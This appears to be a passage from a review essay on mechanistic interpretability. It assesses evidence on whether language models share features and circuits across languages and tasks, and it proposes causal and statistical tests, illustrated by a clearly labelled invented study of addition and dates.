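A direction that transfers between two languages gives better evidence that they represent the same information. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, extended the earlier work on English sentences with gaps to 15 languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They trained a direction in one language, for example to make the model continue "The man near the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", and applied it to equivalent sentences in other languages. They did the same for pronoun gender ("he" or "she") and for sentences with a gap.

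The directions transferred between languages significantly better than in two controls, for all three constructions in all four models. One control applied each direction to a different construction, such as using a number direction on pronoun gender. The other kept the sentence but measured the effect on unrelated words such as "dog", which guards against mistaking a general disruption of the output for transfer.

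Activity along a direction found in one language has the expected effect in another, which supports the claims that both languages share the feature and that the model uses it. This doesn't show how the model works out whether a subject is plural, or how it turns that information into a verb form, so those steps could still differ between languages.

Transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar at every sentence position tested. Language family predicted transfer less reliably. For sentences with a gap, the directions transferred no better within a family than across all languages. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared unit overlap across 57 languages. Structurally similar languages shared more of their units for agreement.

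Boguraev and colleagues consider whether the directions might only match words with their translations. They argue that the link with grammar is evidence against this, but in their data, languages with similar grammar also tend to share more tokens and more words of common origin. Several of their languages use the same name, *Maria*, in the sentences about gender. Their stronger evidence is that directions still transferred between languages with different scripts, and that number directions trained on "is" and "are" also worked on "has" and "have". A similar test for sentences with a gap was mostly inconclusive.

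The amount of sharing also depends on the language pair for features unrelated to grammar. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) listed the ten features most specific to toxic text in each of 13 languages. The lists overlapped most for European languages and in the middle layers. Features found in English also detected toxic text well in Russian and French, but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic. Detection requires only that the features are active on the same kind of content, so this result supports claims about the features' activity and identity, but not about whether the model uses them.

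### Evidence for separate pathways

*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations*, a study of spatial reasoning, is the most direct challenge to the idea that languages share processing. It tested models in English, Chinese and Arabic on three kinds of problems: working out where objects are relative to each other, keeping track of a direction through several turns, and following a series of movements to a final position. The languages partly shared the features that were active most often, but far fewer of those with the largest estimated effect on the output. The paper calls this "mechanistic degeneracy", meaning that similar behaviour comes from different internal pathways.

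If this is right, many features are active across languages, but the model doesn't use most of them across languages. The paper gives no overlap figures for the languages, so it is unclear how much lower the overlap is when measured by causal effect instead of activity. Noise could also lower the overlap, since estimates of causal effect are often noisier than activity counts.

A bigger problem is that some models could barely do the tasks. Llama-3-8B answered between 0 and 4 per cent of questions correctly, so it may not have given its answers in the required form. Qwen2.5-7B scored 23 to 28 per cent on the direction task, which is near chance, and 31 to 62 per cent on the other two. We can learn little about how a model solves a problem in any language from features that influence a wrong answer. Qwen's result on the two easier tasks is more meaningful, but it needs to be replicated on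 problems the model can reliably solve in all three languages.

Even a large drop in overlap would not show that the model uses a different method in each language. In some models, the copying circuits shared fewer than half their connections and still worked on each other's prompts. To show that the pathways differ, researchers would have to test whether the causal features for one language also work in another.

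The evidence that models have language-specific parts is stronger. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* found 540 features in Llama 3.2 1B that were each mostly active in one of 15 languages. Suppressing a language's features made the model worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on the others. But to be counted, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of the examples for its language, which favours features for a language's general style and grammar over features for particular concepts. Most of the language-specific features were in the middle to late layers, whereas features shared by at least nine languages were mainly in the early to middle layers. The model may therefore use shared features to work out what to say and language-specific ones to put it into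 words.

### How much sharing varies between models

Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided the problem of low accuracy by using only maths problems that a model had solved correctly in all six languages. They trained SAEs that allow 128 active features at a time, and measured the share of these that were active in two languages on the same problem. This share was 87–96 per cent in Gemma-3-4B but 4–6 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. In two Qwen models, it rose from 11–15 per cent in the earliest layers studied to 50–62 per cent in later ones.

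They then tested whether the shared features were interchangeable. When a feature was active in both the German and the French solution to a problem, they replaced its German value with its French one and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. A small change could mean that the features have little effect on the predictions, so they also tried values from a different problem. In 86 per cent of comparisons, values from a different problem disrupted the model more than values from the same problem in another language. This suggests that the shared features carry some information about the problem that doesn't depend on the language.

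Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second set of SAEs to produce similar features whenever the model was working on the same problem. This increased the measured overlap between languages at nearly every layer. But swapping values became less disruptive per shared feature at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, 7 of 17 in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma. An SAE can therefore increase the measured overlap without making the features more interchangeable. The differences between models may partly reflect the SAEs, since the researchers trained each one only on its own model's solutions, and Llama had 60 usable problems compared with 202 for the larger Qwen model.

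Features may also be the wrong units for some of these questions. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied how models choose the language of their output. A small set of features could describe the difference between closely related languages, such as Ukrainian and Russian, but changing that difference at the last token did not control which one the model used. Switching the output to English at the last token did work, but features described that switch least well in the layers where it had an effect. A count of shared features could therefore miss a direction that controls the output language.

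### What models share across languages

The swaps in Claude and the directions that transferred between languages are the best evidence for shared processing, because in both cases something found in one language changed the output in another as predicted. The language-specific features and the lower overlap among influential features best support separate pathways. These findings are compatible, since a model can use the same representation of "small" or "plural" in several languages and still rely on different parts of the network to recognise the words and produce the answer.

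The evidence supports the claim that many language models have features or directions, mostly in their middle layers, that carry the same information in several languages, and that the models use some of these in more than one language. How much is shared depends on the model, the task and how similar the languages are. Some evidence suggests that models also use the same operations across languages, such as finding an antonym, but only for a few simple tasks. No experiment has shown that a model solves a whole problem in the same way in two languages. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most 9 billion parameters and one small Claude model from 2024, so we can infer little from it about how much the largest current models share.

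## What evidence should replace overlap

Evidence for a shared feature should match the sense of "shared" the researcher means. The table gives a suitable test for each of the four senses.

| What is shared | Test | Control | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | The unit's response exceeds a minimum size in each task separately | A task with the same prompt and answer format but different content | The response in one task is reliably below the minimum |
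| Information | A decoder fitted to the unit's activity in task A reads the same variable in task B | Shuffled labels and a randomized network | The decoder fails in B, although one fitted to B succeeds, or the activity in B follows a different variable |
| Causal use | Changing the unit's activity changes the output in each task | Equally active units, and an unrelated task | The effect in one task is negligible, even after removing possible backups |
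| Operation | Activity from A, put into B, changes B's answer in the way the stated operation predicts | A task with the same answer format but a different operation | B's answer doesn't change as predicted, or the control activity changes it in the same way |

A statistically insignificant result doesn't refute any of these claims unless the data also rule out an effect large enough to matter.

Transfer tests should also compare sets of equal size. Li and colleagues looked for attention heads that respond to the counts of two symbols in a string. The heads they chose for one ordering of the symbols scored 0.96 on another ordering, where 1 is perfect, but the heads chosen for the second ordering scored only 0.13 on the first. The first set had twelve heads and the second had one, so the difference may have little to do with how the model handles each ordering.

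### From information to use, and from use to role

Hu and colleagues propose five principles for inferring a network's mechanisms from observations. Two of them concern the steps that overlap studies most often skip.

One is the step from information the model represents to information it uses (from information to causal use in the table). Hu and colleagues cite work in which models encoded grammatical properties they didn't need for the task they were trained on.

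An ablation alone can't establish what role a causally relevant feature plays. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state the operation in advance and predict where its effects should appear and which later quantities should or should not change. For example, if a feature represents the number of days to add to a date, changing it from five to three should make the answer two days earlier and leave the month's name unchanged. A general disruption would be unlikely to do this. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should not assign an attention head a meaningful role without matched interventions, even if the head matters to behaviour, carries readable information and has a reversible effect.

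Another principle concerns how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues give the example of a region of the mouse brain that prepares movements. When experimenters briefly silenced it in one hemisphere, the preparatory activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Either side can therefore maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing only one side would not have established.

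Vilas and colleagues start from the task instead of the part. Their framework has four levels, which they illustrate with factual recall:

1. The problem: given "France" and "capital", return "Paris".
2. The algorithm: raise the scores of everything associated with France and everything associated with capitals, combine the scores, and choose the highest.
3. The basic operations: look up stored information when a certain pattern appears in the input.
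4. The implementation: the MLP or attention layers that carry out the lookup.

A model can process two tasks the same way at one level and differently at another. For example, it might use the same MLP block to look up facts for a geography question and a chemistry question, but combine the facts by different algorithms. A claim about shared processing should therefore specify the level.

Vilas and colleagues also call for severe tests, which a wrong explanation would probably fail. A researcher should ask how likely the method is to show that a mechanism is absent when it really is. The positive control in the copying study similarly checked whether the method could detect a difference between mechanisms when there was one.

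Vilas and colleagues' framework makes researchers specify an operation, and Hu and colleagues' principles help them decide whether a particular part performs it. But neither gives a rule for when a result is strong enough.

### Statistical tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed such rules for circuits. Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit:

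- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To estimate the effect of irrelevant connections, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and then remove connections from them.

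Two circuits that other researchers had built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits found in trained transformers, the one for continuing repeated text passed the independence and minimality tests, and the one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The other two, both from GPT-2 small, passed none. One completes a sentence with the right name, and the other completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The researchers could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the name circuit and 50 per cent of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

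These two circuits were still far from arbitrary, since in a more flexible test both reproduced the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's connections. But removing either circuit, by replacing its activity with values from altered prompts, did more damage than removing the whole model. The researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge it.

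A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data provide evidence against it, so a small experiment makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs. A circuit that won on 6 of 20 prompts would pass, because a circuit with a true rate of 40 per cent would do that badly about a quarter of the time. With the same 30 per cent win rate over 1,000 prompts, it would clearly fail. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real difference. A better test for the claim that two tasks use equivalent circuits would presume a difference and require the data to rule out any large one.

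Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, point out that Shi and colleagues test a fixed circuit without checking whether another search would find the same one. When Méloux and colleagues repeated searches on resampled data and with different settings, they often got very different circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a circuit will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset, partly by leaving undecided whether some components belong to it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides confidence intervals for ablation and swapping experiments that remain valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops early.

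All of these methods still require the researcher to choose a sensible intervention. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) kept 67 attention heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the position where the model answers. When the replacements were average values from ordinary text, the right answer's lead fell from 1.13 to about −0.8, which made it look as if the 67 heads could do nothing. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher reports which replacement was used.

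These tests also evaluate one circuit on one task. To support a claim that two tasks share computation, a researcher would have to run the tests on both and add a transfer test.

### An invented study of addition and dates

Suppose a researcher gives a model sums such as "14 + 5 =" and date questions such as "Five days after 14 March is March". Using an SAE with 16,384 features, they find 200 that are active on at least 90 per cent of the sums and 160 that are active on at least 90 per cent of the date questions. Forty features are on both lists, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.125. The researcher suspects that the model adds numbers the same way in both tasks. The numbers that follow are invented.

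For a conjunction test, the researcher writes 1,000 new prompts per task, from 20 templates, and compares each feature's response to them with its response to ordinary text. Because 320 features are on at least one list, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05/320, or about 0.00016. A feature passes in a task if its response is reliably larger than a minimum set in advance. In this test, 180 features pass for sums, 150 for dates and 32 for both, so the researcher can now claim that those 32 respond in both tasks.

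Only 2,000 of the SAE's features are ever active on short prompts with numbers. Two random lists of 180 and 150 of these features would share 13.5 on average. Random pairs of lists matched for how often each feature is active share 19 on average, and only 1 per cent of these pairs share more than 28. The overlap of 32 is therefore larger than these baselines can explain.

The researcher then adds a control task with two numbers and a numerical answer but no addition, such as "Room 14, floor 5. The room number is". Of the 32 features, 20 also respond in this task. These 20 might still help with addition, for instance by representing the number 14, but their activity isn't evidence of anything specific to addition. The other 12 respond in both original tasks for some reason other than the format those tasks share with the control.

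A decoder trained to identify the number to be added from the 12 features' activity during sums can also identify it in date questions. It is right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for a decoder trained on date questions and 11 per cent for guessing among the numbers 1 to 9. The features as a group therefore encode the number in much the same form in both tasks, but the researcher can't yet claim that the model uses this information.

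The researcher ablates the 12 features by replacing their activity with their average on the room-number task, then does the same with 100 random groups of 12 equally active features for comparison.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 12 features | Without a random group, average | Without a random group, worst of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 96% | 71% | 93% | 88% |
| Dates | 90% | 72% | 87% | 81% |
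| Room numbers | 98% | 97% | 97% | 94% |
| Capital cities | 94% | 93% | 93% | 90% |

Removing the 12 features harms performance on sums and dates more than removing any of the random groups does, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or 0.0099, for each task. The model needs the group for both tasks, but not for repeating a number or naming a capital.

This still doesn't establish that any single feature matters in both tasks. Five of them could cause the loss in sums and the other seven the loss in dates. The researcher therefore removes the features one at a time on new prompts and measures the right answer's lead in score. Seven features have a clear effect in both tasks, three only in sums, and two in neither. The researcher can claim that the model uses those seven features in both tasks. It remains unclear whether the model also uses the other five in both, because later parts of the model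 may be compensating for their removal.

In a **transfer test**, the researcher runs the model on "Five days after 14 March is March" but gives the seven features the activations they had on "32 + 3 =", in a layer before the answer becomes readable. The answer should change from 19 to 17 if the features represent the number to add, or to 35 if they represent the finished answer to the sum.

| Source of the activity | Answer changes to 17 |
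|---|---|
| Seven features, from a sum with "+ 3" | 58% |
| Seven features, from a date question with "three days after" | 64% |
| Seven features, from a room-number prompt with a 3 | 6% |
| Seven other equally active features, from a sum with "+ 3" | 2% |

The answer changes to 35 on only 1 per cent of prompts. Activity from date questions also works in sums 55 per cent of the time. So the two tasks share a representation of the number to be added, and the model can use the version from one task to answer the other.

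But the researcher can't claim that the model adds the same way in both tasks. It might use one set of neurons to add this number in sums and another to add it in dates. To test the operation itself, the researcher would have to find the part that combines the two numbers, transfer its inputs from one task to the other, and predict its output, including when it has to carry a ten.

Even the claim about the representation needs limits. If the transfer works on only 15 per cent of questions that cross into another month, such as "Five days after 29 March", the claim should cover only dates within a month. The model also gets 71 per cent of sums right without the 12 features, so much of its ability to add cannot depend on them.

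### When several explanations pass the same test

One objection to causal tests is that they may not identify a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which a system receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. To test a circuit, we hold any part outside it at 0.

| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
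|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the system perfectly. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are interchangeable. The evidence therefore fits several incompatible explanations equally well, a problem called non-identifiability.

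Measured overlap can depend on which parts a circuit search happens to keep, even when the model is the same. Suppose a model uses the same two parts, A and B, for both sums and dates. If the search keeps only A for sums and only B for dates, the overlap is zero, but if it keeps only A for both, the overlap is complete.

The problem can be much larger in trained networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits that did this perfectly, with an average of 536 valid logic-gate interpretations each. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from this kind of search rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, at least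 up to four functions. Language models learn many tasks, so they might be less ambiguous than these networks, but nobody has shown this.

More informative interventions can help. In the two-part example, setting A or B to 1 while X is 0 rules out both smaller circuits. But in a large model, researchers don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish between the explanations.

A claim about shared computation may not require a unique circuit. A researcher can repeat the search several times in each task and test every resulting circuit on the other task. If they all transfer, the claim doesn't depend on which circuit the search found. The copying circuits came close to meeting this test, since they transferred broadly despite their different connections. If only some circuits transfer, the researcher should report the range of results instead of choosing one circuit.

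### Is prediction and control enough?

Some researchers would reply that the search for one true mechanism is misguided, and that an explanation is good if it helps us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They also describe a dispute over a method that finds directions by searching for successful interventions. Critics objected that these interventions could work through pathways the model doesn't normally use. Defenders answered, among other things, that the explanations still allowed people to predict and manipulate the model.

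This position is reasonable if the researcher states the goal. A researcher who wants to change a model's answers about dates may not care whether the model normally uses the pathway they exploit, but one who wants to predict how the model will behave without intervention should. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours the practical view but argues that it still requires controls and estimates of uncertainty, because a method can also seem useful by chance.

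If the goal is practical, such as knowing whether a change that works for sums will also work for dates, the direct evidence is a transfer test. A count of shared features only suggests that the test is worth running.

### The cost of causal tests

Causal tests can take a great deal of computation. Removing each of 16,384 features separately on 1,000 prompts takes about 16 million runs of the model. The same test on a dictionary of 30 million features, like the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would take 30 billion runs. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients, but Méloux and colleagues found that these estimates add noise to effects that already vary greatly between inputs.

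Researchers rarely need to test every feature, though. In the invented study, removing the 12 candidates one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes only 12,000 runs per task. The number of runs for each test can also be modest. If a score lies between 0 and 1, a standard bound that Asiaee uses gives the number of independent tests needed to estimate its average to within ε, with an error probability of at most δ:

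$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

A margin of 0.05 at 95 per cent confidence requires 738 tests. Asiaee's method was 10 to 30 times more efficient in experiments.

Overlap is a sensible way to choose candidates for further testing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical requirements because its purpose is to generate hypotheses. A shortlist with many false leads is acceptable if later tests remove them.

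Features that the screening misses, such as those that matter on only a few prompts, are a bigger problem because nobody tests them. Testing a random sample of the features left off the shortlist gives a rough estimate of how many were missed. But even if none of 200 sampled features has an effect, up to about 1.5 per cent of the rest could still have an effect, or roughly 245 features in a dictionary of 16,384. Screening by overlap can therefore support a claim that certain features are shared, but not a claim that they are the only ones.

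### Where overlap is the right measure

Sometimes a researcher only wants to know when a feature is active. Suppose a company uses a feature to flag prompts about fraud. If the feature is also active on 4 per cent of ordinary accounting questions, those questions will cause false alarms, whether or not the model uses the feature to answer them.

Overlap also helps predict the side effects of removing a feature. Scaling a feature's activation by any factor has no effect where the activation is zero. If someone removes a feature to change the model's behaviour on sums, and the feature is inactive at every token of a coding prompt and its answer, the removal can't affect that answer, provided it changes only the feature's own contribution and not the rest of the SAE's reconstruction. The share of coding prompts on which the feature is ever active, counting even very weak activations, is then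 an upper limit on the share that the removal can affect.

The actual side effects may be much smaller, since the model may not use the feature on those prompts. The limit doesn't apply if the researcher adds a fixed amount of the feature everywhere, because that changes prompts on which the feature was inactive. It also doesn't apply to editing the model's weights, which can affect many features at once. Vilas and colleagues cite a study in which finding the layers that carried a fact did not reliably indicate where to edit it. Researchers have to measure the side effects of these changes directly.
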